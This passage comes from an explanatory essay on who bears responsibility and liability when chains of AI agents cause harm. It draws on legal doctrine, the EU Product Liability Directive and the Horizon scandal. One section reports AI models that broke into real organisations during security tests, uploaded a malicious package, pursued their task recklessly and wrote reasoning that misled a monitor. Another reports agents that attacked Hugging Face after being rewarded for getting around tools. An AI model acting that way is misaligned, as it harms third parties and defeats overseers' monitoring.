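| "Bugs" | Makes a fault look like bad luck | "All language models make mistakes" |
| The computer as scapegoat | Hides the people who should answer | "The agent did it" |
| Ownership without liability | Lets the owner avoid paying | B's terms of service exclude damages |

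Better records help mainly with the problem of many hands. An explanation can also weaken the excuse about bugs, for instance by showing that a simple test would have caught the error, but neither records nor explanations remove a disclaimer from a contract.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) studied accountability in supply chains where one company's AI system depends on services from several others. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which builds on their work, says there is still relatively little evidence about which organisations depend on which. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers may keep what they know about risks confidential, or may not know they have created one. Some risks arise only when two suppliers' products interact, so the clinic could question every company thoroughly without finding one that had known about the danger.

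*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes causal attribution, which identifies the agent whose actions caused the harm, from principal attribution, which identifies the person or organisation that authorised the action. If C got the strength wrong, C's lookup caused the error. But C was working for B, and the clinic may never have agreed to C's involvement. A signature on B's reply provides some evidence of whom B was acting for, but almost no evidence of what caused the error.

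Sometimes no single step is decisive. Suppose that 40 clinics hear of a shortage and each has its agent order 25 extra vials. The distributor has 600 spare vials, the agents ask for 1,000, and some patients go without. If any one clinic had ordered normally, the others would still have asked for 975, so no single order passes the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each clinic a responsibility of 1/16, because 15 others would have to order normally before one clinic's order made the difference.

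Every clinic added a reasonable safety margin, and together the margins were too large. This explanation is complete, and it suggests a remedy: a limit on extra vials. Who can impose one depends on how the agents are governed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems that one organisation controls, systems where several organisations follow agreed rules, and open networks with no central authority. The distributor could set a limit for its own customers, but an open network might have nobody able to set one.

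### Can a formula assign responsibility?

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to make responsibility computable. By provenance they mean records of what each part of the system did, what it caused and what each party knew. They measure the causal contribution of a party p to a harm ω in a run τ as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where τ₋ₚ is a run in which p's relevant decisions have been removed or neutralised. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it couldn't. Any responsibility that remains goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring, but failed to.

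Suppose that the companies share every log and can rerun every agent. They find that the vague order, C's wrong answer and B's failure to check it together gave a 90% chance of the wrong vials. They then correct one party's conduct at a time. If nothing is left over for institutions, the shares are:

| Party | Chance of wrong vials after correction | κ | Share if all could foresee the harm | Share if the clinic could not |
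|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10% | 80 points | 40% | 0% |
| Distributor | 50% | 40 points | 20% | 33% |
| C's operator | 10% | 80 points | 40% | 67% |

The last two columns use the same facts about what the agents did, but the clinic bears 40% of the responsibility in one and none in the other, depending on whether it should have expected a vague order to go wrong. Hu and colleagues would ask what a reasonably informed party in the clinic's position should have anticipated. Records can show what warnings the clinic received, but somebody still has to decide how much care the clinic should have taken.

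A similar decision affects κ. The distributor's 40 points assume that B should have checked C's answer. If the companies had agreed that B could rely on C, B would have done nothing that needed correcting, and its contribution would be zero. In the shortage, κ is zero for every clinic, so all the responsibility goes to institutions. If no institution had the power to prevent the shortage, the formula holds nobody responsible.

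Hu and colleagues accept that people have to settle questions of foreseeability, authority and obligation, and want this done before the system goes into use. Their formula would then make disagreements about values visible, which is an advantage over an investigator's unexplained verdict. But they go too far in calling provenance the only viable basis for assigning responsibility, since strict liability can make a company pay without an inquiry into how the error happened.

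Their experiments support a narrower claim. On four benchmarks, programs that read the beginning of a run predicted failure much better than chance. Such predictions could help an operator stop an agent in time, but they don't measure how much each party contributed to the failure. In one example, Hu and colleagues trace a warning sign, an off-target web search, to a developer who failed to set limits on searches. The log contains the search, but it doesn't show whether the developer had a duty to set those limits.

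### When Anthropic's models broke into real systems

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Each model was asked to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

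In one test, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. With better logs they might have traced it to Anthropic's tests, but they could not have learned from those logs why a model ordered to attack a fictional company attacked a real one.

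Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks. In July it said the models had believed they were in a simulation, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as intended. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and disclosed a fourth incident. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

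Several experiments on Mythos 5 contributed to the change:

- Researchers showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only 1% of its actions.
- The researchers returned to the moment before the model committed to uploading the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it said that this might be so rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, as it did without the added signs.
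- When they told it outright that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues expected AI systems to avoid the biases that make people's explanations unreliable, because software can store its intermediate steps exactly. Anthropic had an exact copy of what Mythos 5 wrote as it worked, but the text was still misleading. It misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

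Nobody outside Anthropic had the training records either. The company found no single root cause in them, but it found that it had left out some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, which it now calls a mistake. A version of the model trained with more of these exercises scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

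Anthropic was responsible for the models throughout, but the new explanation gave it more to fix. An operational failure requires sealed test machines and clearer instructions, while biased reasoning also requires different training.

The facts do not show how responsibility should be divided between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic wrote in July that checks on either side could have prevented the incidents, and that it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. That commitment does not establish who was at fault. An outsider would need the companies' contract to work out what each had owed the other.

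### Relying on the company under scrutiny

Anthropic gave readers reason to take its September account seriously by withdrawing an interpretation that had favoured the company, admitting a training mistake and publishing the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. But it also chose the questions, ran the experiments and relied heavily on language models to grade the results. An outsider who doubted the July explanation could not have run the tests that overturned it.

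Outside scrutiny can help even before it produces any conclusions. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident. It found the transcripts that led it to that incident while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their agreement provides for an eight-week investigation, which the two can extend, and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

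METR had less time at OpenAI, where two of its staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days in the company's offices after the Hugging Face break-in (METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, notes in a post about the report that OpenAI had defined which week was in scope. OpenAI also redacted parts of the report, although METR says these were not important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR made clear that this was not a full root-cause investigation.

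Platformer points out that nobody had required OpenAI to publish so much detail. An important part of the explanation came from the company itself. Axios reports that OpenAI found some models had received rewards in training after getting around broken tools, which may have reinforced the behaviour.

The same case shows that a company may not know that its own agents are responsible. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its models had carried out the attack. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

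### Blaming whoever is most visible

The opposite danger is that a tidy record can make the search for a culprit seem finished. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the person who takes the blame protects the system and the company behind it.

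Suppose a pharmacist at the clinic had to approve B's confirmation. The log contains her name, the time and the text "10 mg/ml", so she is easy to blame. It does not show that the clinic gave her an hour to approve 200 orders, or 18 seconds for each. Somebody set that workload, but not in a message between agents. Adding her signature and a more exact time to the log would document her part in more detail but reveal nothing about that decision.

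People under pressure to close a case may blame agent B because its name is on the confirmation, much as the language models blamed the step where a fault first became visible.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By these standards, the pharmacist bears some responsibility because she could have stopped the order. The manager who gave her 18 seconds to read it probably bears more, though the manager's name is not in the record.

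## Assigning liability when the record cannot show the cause

A court has to decide who pays even when nobody can establish what happened. It relies on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence is too weak. In a civil case, the burden normally falls on the claimant, the person asking for money. English and American courts require the claimant to show that the claim is more likely true than not. German courts generally require more, because the judge has to be convinced.

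Suppose the clinic has paid the injured patient €100,000 and sues the distributor to get it back, arguing that B handled the order carelessly. The clinic's record fits four histories, and the clinic can't show how likely each one is. The judge therefore can't conclude that carelessness at the distributor was the probable cause, and the clinic loses. It could lose even if the distributor had been careless, because the evidence may never have left the distributor's computers.

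The rule that whoever sues must prove their case is sensible in general, since otherwise anybody could sue a company and win unless the company disproved the claim. But it works badly when the defendant holds all the evidence. Courts and legislators have made exceptions for such cases, and many of these use a presumption, which treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. An inference is weaker, because a judge or jury may draw it but doesn't have to.

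### A barrel, an operation and two hunters

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a man was walking past a flour dealer's shop in Liverpool when a barrel fell from a window and injured him. He couldn't show what anyone inside had done wrong. The court still ruled for him, because barrels don't normally fall out of buildings unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

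American courts traditionally apply the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur if the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without carelessness, the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and the claimant didn't contribute to it. In most states, the jury may then infer that the defendant was careless. The defendant can respond with evidence that it took proper care or that something else was the likely cause.

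*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) extended the idea to a group. A patient woke from an appendix operation with pain in his shoulder, and the muscles around it later wasted away. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The California Supreme Court held that everyone who had controlled his body or the instruments could be required to explain their conduct. At the retrial, most of the defendants testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge still found every defendant liable, probably including some who had done nothing wrong.

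In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet that could have come from either gun hit him in the eye. Ordinarily, a claimant must show that a defendant "more likely than not" caused the harm. Each hunter had only a 50% chance of having hit him, so under that rule neither would have been liable. The court instead required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. Neither could, so the victim could recover the full amount from either. To use this rule, a claimant must first show that every defendant was careless and that at least one of them caused the harm.

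### When the missing records are the defendant's

Courts can also hold missing evidence against the party that should have it, which is called drawing an adverse inference. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

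American federal courts now apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to lost electronic records. A party must take reasonable steps to preserve records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it fails to, and nobody can replace the lost records, the court may remedy the disadvantage to the other side. But the court may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them, so a defendant can defeat the presumption by showing that the loss was an accident.

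This wouldn't help the clinic if B overwrote its memory on the night of the order, before anyone had complained. It might help if the distributor deleted the memory a week after receiving the clinic's complaint. As soon as the clinic discovers the wrong strength, it should therefore demand in writing that the distributor preserve B's state and logs.

### Goods that pass from carrier to carrier

Rail freight in the nineteenth century raised a similar problem of assigning liability. A crate might travel over three companies' lines and arrive broken. The sender knew its condition at the start and the recipient knew it at the end, but neither could see what happened in between.

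American courts responded by presuming that the damage had happened on the last carrier's line if the first carrier had received the goods in sound condition and the last had delivered them damaged. The last carrier could escape liability by showing that the goods were already damaged when it took them over. This gave every carrier a reason to inspect goods at each handover and record their condition. In *Chicago & North Western Railway v. Whitnack Produce* (1922), the US Supreme Court confirmed that the presumption still applied alongside newer legislation.

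That legislation was the Carmack Amendment of 1906. Railways had been writing contracts that made each of them liable only for damage on its own line, which left the shipper to find out where the damage had happened. Under the amendment, the carrier that first accepts the goods is liable for damage by any carrier on the route. Later versions also let the shipper sue the carrier that delivers them, and the law now covers trucks as well as trains. The shipper has to prove that:

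- the goods were in good condition when the first carrier took them,
- they were damaged or missing on arrival, and
- the loss was worth a certain amount.

To avoid paying, the carrier must then show that it wasn't negligent and that the damage came from one of five causes: an act of God, a public enemy, the shipper's own act, a public authority, or the nature of the goods. In *Missouri Pacific Railroad v. Elmore & Stahl* (1964), a load of melons arrived in Chicago spoiled. The jury found that the railways weren't negligent, but they still had to pay because they couldn't show that the nature of the melons was the sole cause of the spoilage.

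A carrier that pays can recover the money from the carrier that caused the damage. The railways then have to find out which carrier that was, and they know each other's routes and records much better than the shipper does.

Sometimes nobody, including the carriers, can establish which of several successive carriers caused the damage. Under the CMR, a 1956 convention on international road haulage, they then divide the compensation in proportion to their shares of the transport fee. If three carriers earned €500, €300 and €200 and the damage is €10,000, they pay €5,000, €3,000 and €2,000.

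Under these laws, the shipper's claim depends on whether the goods were sound at the start and damaged at the end, which a boundary record can show even if it can't show where the damage happened. The Carmack Amendment covers physical goods, so it would apply to vials broken on a truck but not to the messages between A and B. Legislators or the companies would have to create a similar rule for delegated tasks.

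### Who would pay for the vials under these rules

The table assumes that the clinic has only its original record. It also assumes that courts would extend the older rules to chains of agents, which is uncertain.

| Rule | Who would probably bear the loss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | The clinic | It can't show that carelessness at the distributor was the probable cause |
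| *Byrne v Boadle* | The clinic | Its own vague wording may have contributed, and B may not have controlled the source of the error |
| *Ybarra v. Spangard* | The distributor and C's operator, if the clinic knows about C | They can examine their own agents, though courts have seldom applied this rule outside medicine |
| *Summers v. Tice* | The clinic | It can't prove that each of the other companies was careless |
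| Adverse inference | The clinic, unless the distributor deliberately destroyed records | Routine overwriting isn't enough |
| A rule like the Carmack Amendment | The distributor, if the order was sound when B received it | The distributor could then try to recover from C's operator |

The condition in the last row is a serious obstacle because the companies disagree about whether "the usual strength" was a sound instruction, whereas a railway clerk can see whether a crate is broken. The distributor would call that instruction the shipper's own act. If A had written "1 mg/ml", the two messages alone would prove the breach, and the clinic wouldn't need these special rules.

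The patient is in a better position than the clinic under *Byrne* and *Ybarra* because the patient had no part in the wording. The patient could also sue the clinic, whose staff administered the drug and could have read the label.

### Software under the new EU Product Liability Directive

European law is about to make claims like the patient's easier. The revised Product Liability Directive (EUR-Lex, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court has to consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning and its foreseeable interaction with other products.

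Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm,
- damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes, and
- loss or corruption of data not used professionally.

The patient could therefore claim for the overdose, but the clinic couldn't claim for the useless vials. The clinic or its insurer can bring the patient's claim, however, if it has compensated the patient and taken over the patient's rights.

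The distributor may count as B's manufacturer even if it has never sold B, because the definition includes a company that develops a product for its own use. If the distributor authorised or consented to the connection with C, it would also be liable for a defect in C that caused the harm. The patient then wouldn't need to know whether B or C got the strength wrong. The outcome is less clear if B found C by itself and nobody at the distributor knew. A court might decide that the distributor had consented by letting B choose its own delegates.

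The wrong catalogue is also a difficult case. According to the directive's introductory recitals, information isn't a product. But a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions can count as a component. The patient's lawyer would probably argue that the catalogue was such a service for B.

The directive also lets an injured person who can't identify a liable company in the EU ask the seller to name one or to name its own supplier. A seller that does neither within a month becomes liable itself. This would be a useful model for undisclosed sub-delegation, since a company that kept its delegate secret would have to pay damages in the delegate's place.

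### Disclosure and the five presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, in which case the distributor couldn't just hand over unexplained logs. A defendant that shows it needs evidence can ask for disclosure from the claimant too. But if the claimant is the patient, an order against the claimant doesn't by itself give the distributor the messages between the clinic's pharmacist and A.

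Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant, who must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then adds five presumptions:

| Trigger | What the court presumes | Possible use in the vial order |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The distributor withholds B's log |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | B lacks a safety function that the law requires |
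| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect | B orders 10 mg/ml although A wrote "1 mg/ml" |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | An overdose follows a tenfold error in strength |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can reconstruct why B wrote 10 |

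The defendant can rebut each of them. The distributor might restore B's saved state and show that B handles such orders correctly, or show that B reasonably relied on the clinic's last order.

The last presumption comes closest to addressing opaque agents. Under the recitals, someone claiming over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. But the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", a word the directive doesn't define. If it means "more likely than not", the presumption would add little in a country where that is already enough to win. It would help more in Germany, where courts normally require a higher degree of certainty. Error rates from many orders set limits on the probability of causation, which could help the patient show that a causal link is likely.

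The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that never kept a log has nothing to disclose, so the first presumption may not apply to it. The last presumption could still apply, because the missing log makes the patient's case harder to prove.

If the distributor controlled B's updates, it can't escape liability by showing that B was safe when it first went into use and that a later update made it defective. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence. If C was a component of B, C's operator isn't liable for a defect in B that came from B's design or from the distributor's instructions. This defence resembles the *Spearin* rule for contractors. Carelessness at the clinic, such as failing to read the label, would not reduce what the distributor owes the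 patient.

### How far the member states have got

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than the original text stated. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products, so a claim over B would normally fall under the old rules if the distributor put B into service in November. According to the recitals, a substantial modification through a software update can bring a product under the new rules. This could happen unnoticed to an agent whose operator often changes its model and tools.

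Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to digitalhandwerk.rocks' *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

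A claimant generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the patient would depend on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Results may differ even between countries that have new laws. Reed Smith notes that the proposals in Finland and Sweden describe the "excessive difficulties" in less demanding terms, which could make the presumption easier to use there and may conflict with the directive. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the practical effects in Germany to become clear only with the first court decisions.

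### The withdrawn directive, logging duties and California

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have covered the clinic's own losses. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including those by businesses. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what an AI system did or failed to do. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. The clinic is left with contract law and ordinary national negligence rules.

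The EU's AI Act could strengthen the presumptions in the Product Liability Directive. The directive's recitals say that a court should presume a product is defective if it lacks legally required logging functions. But the AI Act's logging duties may never cover B, and they have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

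Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame somebody else, and the claimant still has the burden of proof. In the vial order, AB 316 would stop the distributor from claiming that B caused the harm autonomously, but it wouldn't help the clinic show what B did wrong.

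### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A presumption can also protect the party with the records. The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded the money from subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

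English law once required anyone who used computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that this requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, was removed in 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The flaw, according to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, is that anyone without access to the system is unlikely to have the evidence needed to rebut this presumption.

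The same thing happened in a civil case, when the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster, over a shortfall of about £25,000. In January 2007, the court held that he had to prove that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He had no lawyer and no access to Horizon's internal records, and he lost. The order to pay the Post Office's legal costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him. In 2019, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions.

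The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), but reform has been slow. On 10 March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew it after talks with the minister, who seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot said the minister had told him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that India requires formal authentication. He also asked what would happen in civil cases, which the Criminal Procedure Rules don't cover.

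The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on encouraging compliance with existing conditions for using computer evidence. This is a much smaller change than abolishing the presumption, which appears to be still in force.

The vial order could lead to a similar dispute. The distributor might produce a printout recording that B read "10 mg/ml" in the clinic's standing order. If a court presumed that B's computer was working, the clinic would have to find a fault in a system it can't inspect. Under the Product Liability Directive, by contrast, the distributor might have to disclose B's records or face a presumption against it.

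### Liability firebreaks

Companies could also decide in advance where liability stops. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes "liability firebreaks" for long chains of agents. At agreed points, an agent would have to either take full responsibility for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and get renewed authority from the human at the start. The paper proposes stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or emailing an outsider, than for writing a draft.

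Under such a rule, B could pass the lookup to C only if the distributor accepted liability for C's answer or the clinic gave permission. If the distributor accepted liability, the clinic could claim compensation from it regardless of whether B or C made the mistake, much as a shipper can claim from the first carrier. The GDPR already makes a data processor liable to its customer for the subcontractors it hires.

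The proposal's advantage is that the companies settle who is liable before anything goes wrong. But an agent has no money, so a firebreak is worth only as much as the assets or insurance of the agent's operator. A firebreak also relies on B to stop when it should, and a clinic that receives hundreds of requests for permission may approve them without reading them. It also doesn't settle whether the clinic's own instruction was at fault. For that, the agents would have to challenge ambiguous requests, which Tomašev and colleagues also recommend.

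### Do presumptions put the cost in the right place?

The best argument for presumptions is their effect on record-keeping. For example, a distributor might face 20 claims a year for €50,000 each. If its agent was at fault in eight of them, good logs would show which eight.

| | Pays without logs | Pays with logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant must prove fault | €0 | €400,000 |
| Court presumes fault | €1,000,000 | €400,000 |

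Keeping logs costs the distributor €400,000 a year if the claimants have the burden of proof and can obtain any logs that exist, but saves it €600,000 if the court presumes fault. Presuming fault also puts pressure on the company that can restore the agent, question its suppliers and correct the fault, none of which the patient can do.

The example assumes that logs show the cause, and they often don't. A distributor could save everything and still be unable to explain B's answer, for instance because the provider has withdrawn the model. It would then pay for harm that may not have been its fault, as the railways did with the melons. Holding it liable can still be defensible when the alternative is to leave the loss with an injured patient, since a company can insure itself and spread the cost over its customers. The case for liability is weaker between two companies of similar size, particularly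 if the claimant wrote the vague instruction.

Small vendors have more reason to worry, because under the Product Liability Directive an injured person can demand the full amount from any of the companies liable for the same harm. If C's operator has five employees, one serious claim could ruin it, even if others were mostly at fault. The directive allows a manufacturer that uses a small company's software as a component to agree not to recover the money from that company, but a large manufacturer may refuse. Nobody can yet measure how many small vendors the new rules will deter.

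Contracts can also move the loss to a company that is no better placed to investigate. The directive prevents companies from limiting their liability to the injured person, but the distributor could still require C's operator to reimburse it for every claim. The distributor would then have less reason to keep good logs of B, and C's operator would pay for errors inside an agent it can't see. The same could happen in road haulage, since the CMR lets carriers agree among themselves to divide the compensation differently.

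A fairer contract would make each company bear the loss if it couldn't produce the agreed records for its own agent. If all the records were complete but the cause was still unclear, the companies could split the compensation in proportion to their fees, as the CMR provides. C's operator might have earned only a few cents for the lookup, so its share of €100,000 could be small enough for it to survive.
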